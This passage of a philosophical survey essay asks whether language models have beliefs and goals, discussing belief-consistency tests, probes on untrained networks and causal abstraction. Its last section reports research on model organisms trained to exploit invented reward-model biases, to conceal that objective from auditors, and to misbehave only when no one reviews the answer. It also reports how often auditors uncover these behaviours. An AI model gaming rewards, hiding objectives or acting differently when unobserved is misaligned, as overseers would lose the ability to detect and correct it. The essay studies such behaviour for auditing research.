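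That doesn't rule out the state being a belief, because people also come to believe things they have merely heard often. But it is a reason to test an implanted belief with questions that go beyond the wording of the documents. A model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should include it in a walking tour of the Colosseum and estimate a long journey from the tower to the Louvre. A model that has only learned what to say about the tower may answer "Rome" when asked where it is, then plan the visit in Paris.

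Hidden beliefs are a severe test for probes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that activation-based detectors were much less accurate on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models that were only told to lie.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can also look for beliefs without looking inside the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, September 2026) does this by adopting the interpretationist's test of whether attributing beliefs predicts behaviour. Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. They took 500 cases of each kind and gave nine models 16 different prompts about each case.

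Three prompts asked how likely the answer was, once as a number and twice as a choice from five options. The other 13 asked for a decision. Some of these were the same decision in different words. In the kidney cases, for example, a model might have to:

- recommend a test if the probability of disease is at least 10 per cent;
- recommend a test or not, given that missing a sick patient is 9 times as costly as testing a healthy one;
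- accept or decline a bet that gains 9 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point if not.

If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet has a positive expected value when 9*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.1. A model with one stable degree of belief should therefore give matching answers to all three.

Smolin and Wilder represent that degree of belief by a number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, which they infer from some of the responses and use to predict the others. Without restrictions the test would be trivial. Any 16 yes-or-no answers fit into 16 binary digits, so *z* could be a code for all of a model's answers, however inconsistent, with a separate rule for reading off each one. They rule this out by requiring the probability of a "yes" to follow a simple formula:

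logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0

Here logit(*z*) is ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), and each prompt has its own α and β. Since β is positive, a higher *z* makes "yes" more likely. If a prompt has α = 2.2 and β = 1, the model is equally likely to recommend a test or not when *z* is about 0.1. It recommends one about 79 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.3, and about 22 per cent when *z* is 0.03.

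Two further restrictions make *z* behave like a belief. The probability a model states must equal *z* on average, and the 16 responses must be independent of one another once *z* is fixed, so that everything they have in common comes from *z*. Smolin and Wilder also tested the predictions on cases they had not used to fit the formulas.

For the most capable models, *z* predicted the held-out responses well. Its concordance (the proportion of pairs of cases it put in the right order) was between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5, and it accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. Both measures were much lower for the weaker models, whose answers rose only loosely with *z*. These models were also often more reluctant to act when the prompt presented the decision as a bet, an effect that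 was almost absent in the strongest models.

This is good evidence that a strong model's answers depend on a single estimate, and against the common complaint that models contradict themselves whenever somebody rewords a question. But the test sets a low standard for belief in the ordinary sense. In the kidney cases, a spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk from age and blood pressure and compared it with each threshold would also pass. No such spreadsheet could do what the strongest models did in a further test, where formulas fitted to two subjects and two ways of wording the decision still predicted their answers well on a third subject and a third wording.

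The result also does not solve the problem of content. If a model consistently imitated a cautious doctor, its *z* would predict its answers just as well, but that *z* would be the doctor's estimate. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Who holds the belief

If *z* is a belief, it could belong to the model (a particular set of weights) or to an instance (those weights plus the text of one conversation). Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases for each subject. They had each model reason about each case five separate times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability five times from each piece of reasoning. This gave 750 answers for each model and subject.

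The reasoning that came before an answer typically explained about half of the variation in answers to the same case, with answers tending to agree more closely when they followed the same reasoning. If the weights alone determined the belief, the choice of reasoning should have made no difference. Responses given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than responses given after the same reasoning did.

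So both the weights and the conversation contribute to the estimate, which fits Chalmers's distinction. The weights give the model a disposition to make certain judgements about patients like this one, and the reasoning leads to a particular judgement. It doesn't follow that each conversation contains a separate believer. A doctor who thought through the same case on Monday and again on Friday might reach different estimates, and we would say that one person had changed her mind. We say this partly because she can remember Monday's estimate and correct it. Two conversations with a language model normally have no such link, so a different estimate in the second wouldn't count as the model changing its mind.

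A probe reading from one conversation is evidence about the judgement in that conversation. To attribute a belief to the model, a researcher has to repeat the reading after many different lines of reasoning and see how much of it stays the same.

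## Content found in networks that have learned nothing

A probe for beliefs is more convincing if it finds none in a system that has none. An untrained language model is such a system, because its weights are random numbers and it has not learned any words, facts or goals. Researchers have run several of their methods on untrained networks, and many of the methods still produced findings.

### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

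In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The neuroscientists had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialised version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations in each layer over the words of each sentence. They took the directions in which these averages varied most and tested whether each correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some correlations in the untrained network were statistically significant. A linear probe also reached an accuracy that the paper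 calls "nontrivial" on sentences it had not been trained on.

Chance can easily explain the correlations, but not the probe's accuracy. If a researcher tests 50 directions in each of 12 layers, about 30 of the 600 tests will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and according to the paper, few of its correlations are likely to survive that.

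### What a probe can fit

BERT's activations, like GPT-2's, have 768 dimensions, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit any labels on 300 points. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points in every possible way, unless they lie in a row. It can't always do this with four points. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. Each extra dimension raises the limit of three points by one, so in 768 dimensions the limit is 769.

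The algebra gives the same result. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The probe fits perfectly if

*w·x*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ for every sentence *i* from 1 to 300.

This is 300 equations with 769 unknowns. Write *X* for the table whose rows are the activations, each with a 1 added at the end for the constant. If no row is a combination of the others, one solution is

(*w*, *b*) = *X*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹*y*

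whatever the labels are. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to label the sentences, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the probe can fit them all, including labels from coin tosses.

The researcher can correct this by fitting the probe to 270 sentences, testing it on the 30 held out, and repeating the process until every sentence has been tested. A probe fitted to labels assigned by coin toss will get about half of the held-out sentences right.

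But a probe on a random network can pass this test when the labels are real. Take the simplest case, in which the network gives each word a fixed random list of numbers *v* and does nothing else. The average for a sentence of *n* words is then

*x* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ)/*n*.

The fitting procedure can choose *w* so that *w·v* is 1 for "superb", −1 for "dreadful" and 0 for several hundred other words. The probe then counts "superb" and "dreadful", which works fairly well on new reviews too, even though the network has only passed the words on to the probe.

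A null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism being sought, shows how much of the accuracy is possible without that mechanism. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Network and labels | Accuracy on the sentences used for fitting | Accuracy on new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, labels from coin tosses | 100% | 50% |
| Random network, real labels | 100% | 70% |
| Trained network, real labels | 100% | 72% |

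The three probes look equally good without held-out data. If the researcher used held-out data but no null model, they would compare 72 per cent with 50 and attribute the 22-point difference to training, which added only 2 points.

### Testing against random networks

*Dead Salmons* turns this comparison into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to *B* random versions of the network and counts how many, *k*, score at least as well as the trained one. The *p*-value is

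*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

If 30 of 100 random networks reached 72 per cent, *p* would be 31/101, or about 0.31, and the trained network's score would be unremarkable. Even 20 random networks are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level, since the smallest possible *p* is then 1/21.

The paper tried the test on three kinds of probe, each time with 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, though the later layers moved further above them.
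- **Parts of speech.** Probes on 500 sentences identified nouns, verbs and so on most accurately in the middle layers. Only those layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
- **Places.** Probes on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The researchers randomised everything except the embeddings, the vectors with which the model starts for each piece of text. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in position, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained model's last layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

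In the test with places, the comparison network deliberately kept the trained model's embeddings, so it had learned something. Randomising only the other layers tests what they add to the embeddings. To test what all of the training adds, the embeddings have to be randomised too. A researcher has to choose the comparison network that matches the claim.

The probe's accuracy on sentiment is not good evidence that BERT has a state for whether a review is positive, because the words alone give nearly the same accuracy. BERT may still have such a state. Phrases such as "far from superb", for which counting words gives the wrong answer, would make a better test.

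*Dead Salmons* separates four kinds of error:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample or the random starting values, or the researcher has not corrected for the number of tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a straight direction and the network uses a curve.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
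- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** The researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations, and claims that the network works out sentiment.

The demonstration with 300 sentences involves both estimation error and a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null models can deal with much of the mismatch. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with, because when explanations fit equally well, neither more data nor comparison with a random network will show which is correct.

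### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders have no labels to fit, but they may still appear to find content in untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained models with several random versions. As a control, they also gave every word in the trained model a new random vector each time it occurred, so that no feature could track a particular word.

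To score the features, the researchers took 100 from each autoencoder and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write an explanation of when each was active. Llama then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models and narrowed as model size increased.

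A measure of how many different words activated each feature did separate the models. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on word *i*, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A feature active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activity equally among "dog", "puppy", "leash" and "vet" has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, but in random models the features tended to stay tied to one or a few words. Such features are easy to explain, so they score well. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge unit was not tied to words in this way, since it also responded to pictures.

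Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed its directions at random values. In others they let the directions move only slightly, or fixed at random which texts tended to activate each feature. These autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

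| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Features that a language model can explain | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

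The language models in these comparisons had been trained, so there was something in them to find. It is unclear whether an autoencoder's directions are the model's own vehicles of content or just a convenient way to divide up its activations. The same doubt applies to Gemma's feature for unknown names. A successful intervention, such as strengthening the feature to cause refusals, doesn't show that the direction functions as a unit in the model's own computation.

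### Too many explanations for one small network

Other researchers explain a network by finding a circuit, which is a subset of its neurons and connections that reproduces the network's behavior on its own. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a network small enough for every circuit to be checked. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

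Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500.

An invented network shows how one neuron can have two interpretations. With inputs *A* and *B*, let its first two neurons be

*n*₁ = 10*A* + *B* and *n*₂ = *A* + 10*B*.

The later layers calculate *s* = (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/11 and then output *s* − 2·max(0, *s* − 1).

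| *A* | *B* | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher counts each neuron as "on" when it is above 5. Then *n*₁ stands for "*A* is on" and *n*₂ for "*B* is on", and the later layers do all the computation. If the researcher instead uses a threshold of 0.5 for *n*₁ and 10.5 for *n*₂, then *n*₁ stands for "at least one input is on" and *n*₂ for "both are on", and the later layers only have to combine these into "at least one but not both". Both interpretations fit every row.

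An intervention can help to decide whether *n*₁ stands for *A* or for "at least one input is on". When we run the network with both inputs off but set *n*₁ to 1, the value it has when only *B* is on, the output is 1/11, which rounds to 0. This is correct if *n*₁ stands for *A*, since *A* is off both in this run and when only *B* is on. If *n*₁ stands for "at least one input is on", the output should have been 1.

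Méloux and colleagues also used interventions like this. They tested only two algorithms for XOR, but 159 ways of mapping them onto the network passed every intervention. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

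Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always narrow the choice to one. *Dead Salmons* describes a network in which two neurons each copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is. A circuit containing just one of the neurons, whichever it is, reproduces the output perfectly, so there are two equally simple explanations. Turning on each neuron separately while the input is off shows that both can affect the output. More interventions can rule out explanations that fit perfectly and never add new ones, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions to try.

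These networks had learned XOR, so they are not cases of absent content. But they show that a neuron can have several candidate contents even when researchers can measure everything about it.

### Any algorithm in any network

Instead of looking for a circuit, researchers can start with an algorithm and search for it in the activations. This approach is called causal abstraction, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested how much it depends on the search. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The search has four steps:

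1. Propose an algorithm. Here it has one inner variable, which records the order of the names and determines the answer.
2. Fit a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new numbers, some of which are supposed to stand for that variable.
3. Replace those numbers with the ones from another sentence, convert everything back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish.
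4. Check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

The proportion of correct answers in step 4 is the interchange-intervention accuracy. Researchers usually require φ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto every network that meets five conditions:

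- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Some activations in each layer would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because no two sentences produce the same activations, so the map can send each sentence separately to whatever activations will produce the required answer.

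The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't meet its last condition, but the experiments do. With a sufficiently complex map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy on the names task in randomly initialised Pythia models. On a task about whether pairs of inputs matched, they reached over 80 per cent in a small random network. The largest Pythia model they used began to learn the names task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the complex map was almost perfectly accurate from the start of training.

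Linear maps followed the model's own progress more closely, which seems a good reason to prefer them. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this preference formally, and their linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network itself, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps also pick up spurious connections, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this doesn't settle where the network represents each variable.

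Sutter and colleagues found that a map had low accuracy on sentences with names it had not been trained on. This suggests a better restriction, which is to require that a map work on new names. A map that picks out the variable for the order of the names should work whichever names are used.

### Putnam's automata and Searle's wall

The theorem revives an old argument about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the right structure.

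Suppose that a program for an office door goes through the states *locked*, *unlocked*, *locked*, *unlocked*. Over the same four seconds, a wall goes through four physical states, *m*₁ to *m*₄, which are all slightly different. Now define:

- *locked* = *m*₁ or *m*₃
- *unlocked* = *m*₂ or *m*₄

By this mapping, the wall has run the program. Somebody who wanted a different program could have chosen a different mapping afterwards.

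The usual reply is to require that the mapping also cover what would have happened with other inputs, so the wall would have to respond correctly if a guard typed a different message. The states must also cause one another in the way the program requires, and separate parts of the program should correspond to separate parts of the object. The wall fails because the mapping covers only the four states that occurred. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds a requirement that the system produce independent outputs for distinct inputs, which relabelling a wall's states can't achieve.

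A random network is a harder case than a wall because it has inputs, separate parts and definite responses to interventions, and it gives different outputs for different sentences. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers had presumed causal and counterfactual restrictions would defeat Putnam's argument. It concludes from Sutter and colleagues' result that these restrictions don't defeat the argument if the mapping is otherwise unrestricted, since every network then implements every algorithm under minimal conditions.

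So the restriction has to apply to the mapping. Requiring it to be linear is simple but hard to justify, because networks may store some things nonlinearly. It seems better to require that the mapping work on new cases, and that it work much better on the trained network than an equally complex mapping does on random networks. If the answers are in the mapping rather than the network, it will tend to fail at least one of these tests.

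### Which theories assign nothing

Random networks do carry information. Sutter and colleagues argue that a transformer, the design behind most language models, almost certainly preserves its whole input when its weights are first set. Heap and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder on a random network may be accurately describing a simple computation that passes on the structure of the text. Like a cipher, a random network turns a film review into a code from which a probe can recover some of the words, but nothing in the network has the function of indicating that the film is good.

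A theory of content should therefore imply that the network carries the information but does not represent the film as good. Some theories already imply this, but others need an extra condition.

| Theory | What a random network's states represent | Condition needed |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone | Anything in the input that they correlate with | Selection or use |
| Information and selection by training | Nothing, because there was no training | None |
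| Structural match alone | Almost anything | The system's success must depend on the match |
| Role in reasoning | Anything, if the mapping is free | A restriction on the mapping |
| Interpretationism | Nothing, because no beliefs explain its meaningless output | None |

The use condition has to require more than that a state has effects. If a researcher changes an activation in a random network, the output will usually change too, but neither output is a success or a failure at anything. A theory that required only information and this kind of causal power would still assign the network far too much content.

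Selection also helps explain how a probe can be right about a film while the network represents nothing about it. Fitting selected the probe's weights because they separated good reviews from bad ones, so the probe's output can have the function of indicating a good review. This content is real, but it belongs to the probe rather than to the network, just as the variable for the order of the names may belong to the alignment map.

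Theories based on roles have the most trouble because they face Putnam's problem directly. If any grouping of activations counts as a state, it is too easy to find one that plays the role Lewis's method assigns to belief. The mathematician Max Newman raised an objection of this kind against Russell in 1928. Lewis later answered similar worries by giving priority to natural properties over gerrymandered ones like "*m*₁ or *m*₃". Researchers who look only for linear directions are in effect proposing a standard of naturalness for networks, and they would have to defend that standard with evidence about how networks work.

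Theories based on selection have a problem with accidental copies. Suppose somebody sets BERT's weights at random and happens to get exactly the weights that training produced. These theories imply that the accidental BERT represents nothing, although it behaves exactly like the trained one. An internalist has to say that the two networks share all their content. Donald Davidson imagined a similar accident in 1987, in which lightning in a swamp creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of him.

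The randomisation test would not settle this dispute. The accidental BERT would get exactly the same scores as the trained one and beat other random networks by the same margin, even though it had learned nothing. The test detects organisation that random weights almost never have. An internalist can treat that organisation as the basis of content, while an externalist can treat it as a sign of training, since in practice nothing else produces it.

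## A goal planted in a model, about things that do not exist

Random networks are useful for comparison because they have learned nothing. Researchers can also test their methods on a model they have trained to have a particular goal, so that there is something to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit biases in the scoring models that developers use in training, but they had made up the biases. We know how the model was trained, but it is less clear whether it has a goal, and what that goal could be about if the biases do not exist.

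### Fifty-two invented biases

Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. Real reward models have faults that a language model can learn to exploit, which is one reason chatbots flatter their users. The synthetic documents in Marks's experiment described 52 invented faults. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it ruins the dish, and lower scores to medical advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The documents also mentioned an invented Oxford study of these biases.

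Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the original training and repeat it with some changes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Their version had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the text of the documents.
2. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt, and a classifier counted the biases that each answer had an opportunity to exploit and did exploit. They paired the answers that had the highest counts with those that had the lowest, and trained the model to favour the first over the second. This method is called direct preference optimisation.
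3. They had Claude try to make the model reveal its objective, and trained the model to prefer answers that concealed it.

The second stage covered 46 of the biases. The researchers removed every example in which any of five others applied, so they could test the model on those five later. The remaining one is probably a supposed bias against answers that admit to flaws in training, since the third stage taught the model to act on it.

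After the second stage, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often, though it had only read about them and had never been rewarded for exploiting them. The researchers also trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers. That model exploited the trained biases more, but the held-out ones less, than it had after only reading the documents. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias applied, and that the model learned from these to ignore it.

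Another test used biases the model had never read about. The researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. Some versions of the article reporting the preference attributed it to reward models, and others to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model whose goal is high scores from reward models should adopt the preference mainly in the first case. In Marks's original model, a version of Claude Haiku, the gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version it grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped.

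### How often auditors find the objective

Four human teams investigated Marks's model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later set AI agents the same problem. A single agent solved it 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. The agents depended on interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data.

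Unusual prompts were less productive. The model revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples when Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message, and in 11.4 per cent when they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant. Both rates were close to zero in the Llama version.

*AuditBench* extends the exercise to 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's interests and a tendency to defend the dignity of inanimate objects. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from sample conversations. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either of two methods, one of which penalised confessions directly. An AI investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

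| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and steer the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and have a helper write many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and have a helper set up many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Chat, and have a helper write many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

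Having the model continue plain text worked 86.6 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on chatting with the model by more than 2.1 points. A model that has learned from documents may reproduce them, and an auditor can then learn what the researchers planted but not whether the model pursues it.

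These rates are changing quickly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a different method of steering towards honesty and reports success rates of about 83 to 91 per cent on the document-trained models, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without steering. But a model may also confess to something nobody planted. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed a model with no planted behaviour to name its goal, and it often made one up, such as promoting its developer. For two of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench*, a judge counted up to 16.5 per cent of the model's answers as confessions.

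In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) planted five behaviours in language models and compared each planted model with a control that lacked the behaviour. The behaviours, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. Ten existing attacks brought them out no more often in the planted models than in the controls. The researchers then trained all the models on blatant examples of each behaviour, updating only a small random fraction of the weights. When they updated 5 per cent, every planted model picked up its behaviour more readily than its control did. When they updated too many weights, the controls learned the behaviour just as well, and when they updated too few, no model learned it.

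The method also works on a behaviour that nobody planted. Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run. Updating 5 per cent of the weights in a small add-on produced 64 per cent of the effect of updating them all. The same treatment produced no tendency to lash out at users or to recommend hard drugs. The method therefore detects a readiness to behave in a certain way, whether or not that readiness comes from a goal.

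### One goal or 51 habits

Marks's model might have one goal, to score highly with reward models, and beliefs about how to achieve it, or it might have 51 habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that for an animal, we can start from a short list of likely drives, such as feeding and fleeing. We have no such list for language models. The planted objective gives us a candidate, but training a model to have a goal doesn't guarantee that it acquires one.

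The held-out biases are weaker evidence for a goal than they appear, because the model had read about all five. Reading that reward models favor chocolate in recipes may make the model more likely to add it. The second stage could then have strengthened a general tendency to act out whatever the documents described. The test with news articles is better evidence, because it compares the same preference with and without reward models. It gives moderate support to a goal in the original model and almost none in the Llama version.

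The Llama researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look at the 20 features that were most active at the point where the model's answers begin. One of these features was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, all of which the documents had listed as biases. It was also active on the documents themselves, including mentions of the Oxford study. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as evidence of a common mechanism behind the behaviours.

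That is possible, but in the original Llama the same feature responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers chose it after seeing what it did. They don't report switching it off. If doing so made all the behaviours disappear together, that would be much better evidence of a single mechanism. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that the weight changes behind planted behaviours are concentrated in a few directions, so a single mechanism is plausible. However, narrow training tends to produce concentrated changes like these, and 51 related habits might share a direction without serving a goal.

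Researchers can also test for a goal more directly. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) say a goal must form before the action it guides, allow different means in different surroundings, and persist while the system carries it out. They gave a coding model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and found 122 attention heads whose outputs encoded the next task.

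- **Before the action.** The researchers could read the next task from these heads more than 90 per cent of the time, three tokens before the model began it.
- **Different means.** They copied the encoding from a Python program into a C++ program. In up to 96 per cent of cases the model carried out at least part of the same task, in C++.
- **Persistence.** The encoding drifted while the model wrote the code, but stayed closer to its starting point than encodings of other tasks did.

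Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions in its prompt, compares them with what it has written so far and computes what remains. It doesn't seem to carry the goal forward from one token to the next. When the researchers changed what the attention heads read from the instructions partway through a task, the model switched to a different task.

The prompt doesn't state a planted objective, so the model can't reread it there. If the model has such a goal, it has to reconstruct it from its weights in every conversation, and perhaps at every token. It could still count as a goal, since people don't think about their ambitions all day either. But the need to reconstruct it makes the second requirement the most useful one here. A model with the goal of getting high scores would switch between bullet points and long paragraphs depending on which the reward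 model favored, while a model with only a habit would use the same format for every reward model.

An interpretationist can ask whether the model has one goal or several separate habits without looking for heads or features. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested whether one hidden number could account for many answers about the same case, and a similar test could work for goals. The model will exploit more biases in some conversations than in others. If a single goal is responsible, a conversation with pointless decimals should also be more likely to contain a film recommendation, whereas separate habits could vary independently.

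### What the goal could be about

Suppose that the model does have a goal. The documents and the training fit at least three different contents:

| What happens | "Do the things on the list" | "Do what reward models score highly" | "Do what anybody reportedly likes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a recipe | Adds chocolate | Adds chocolate | Adds chocolate |
| An article reports that reward models like bullet points | No change | Uses bullet points | Uses bullet points |
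| An article reports that a mathematician likes bullet points | No change | No change | Uses bullet points |
| A reliable source reports that reward models dislike chocolate | Adds chocolate | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

The recipes do not help us choose between these contents, although an auditor would notice them first. The original model's answers to the news articles favour the second content, because the model distinguished reward models from other judges. The Llama model is closer to the first or the third, depending on how often it adopted the new preferences. Nobody appears to have run the test in the last row.

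The possible contents also differ in whether they refer to things that exist. Reward models exist, so a goal of scoring highly with them is about something real. A model with that goal would have false beliefs about how to achieve it, like an employee who wants to please her manager and wrongly thinks that he loves chocolate. The goal of doing the things on the list can also be achieved, because chocolate and recipes exist. Only a more specific goal, such as exploiting the faults that the Oxford study discovered, would be about something that does not exist.

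Even that is not quite certain, because of how the researchers trained the model. In the Llama version, they used a classifier's counts of the listed behaviours as scores. The documents were false about reward models in general, but this second stage of training made something like them true of one scorer. If content depends on what training selected for, the model's state could be about that scorer. The scorer is absent once people are using the model, but a state can be about something absent. Marks's team used reinforcement learning for this stage, so their model also received rewards for behaviour that real reward models do not especially favour.

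To apply Besson's four options for "water" on Dry Earth, let "Oxford bias" stand for the kind of fault that the documents describe. The model uses some state when it reads about Oxford bias. That state could have the content it would have had if Oxford bias were real, a different content that is still about a kind of fault, no content, or a content that isn't about a kind.

An internalist will choose the first option. In a world where the Oxford study took place and reward models really do love chocolate, a laboratory could train the same model on the same words and end up with the same weights. No measurement of the model could distinguish that case from the actual one, so the experiments can't count against this option. They can't support it either, because an externalist would predict the same measurements.

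The second option fits a model that treats the listed behaviours as signs of some underlying fault and responds to new facts about that fault. The 11-point gap is some evidence that the original model does this. But Besson also asks for a referent that explains why the content would be different in the other laboratory's model. The best candidate is the scorer from training. Chocolate and decimal places are connected in that scorer only because the researchers put both on a list, and this connection is not the sort of hidden fault that the documents describe.

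On the third option, the state has no content, although it may still affect what the model writes. The shared feature doesn't refute this, since Evans would accept that a mock thought has causes and effects. To defend this option, an externalist would have to explain the behaviour using only the model's other contents, such as *reward model*, *recipe* and *prefers*. That seems feasible, because each bias is a combination of ordinary concepts. It would be harder if the documents had relied on an invented word without defining it.

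This makes the fourth option attractive. On that option, "Oxford bias" is short for a description, such as "what those documents say reward models like". As we would then expect, the Llama model exploited held-out biases that fitted this description and responded only weakly to new ones that did not. It is also clear what the description applies to, even though the study never took place. For the original model, it remains open whether "Oxford bias" stands for a description or a kind.

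### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

People sometimes find out that what they wanted to serve or please does not exist. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of their motives no longer make sense. An ontology here is an agent's model of what the world contains. The crisis occurs when the agent replaces that model but its goals are still defined in terms of the old one.

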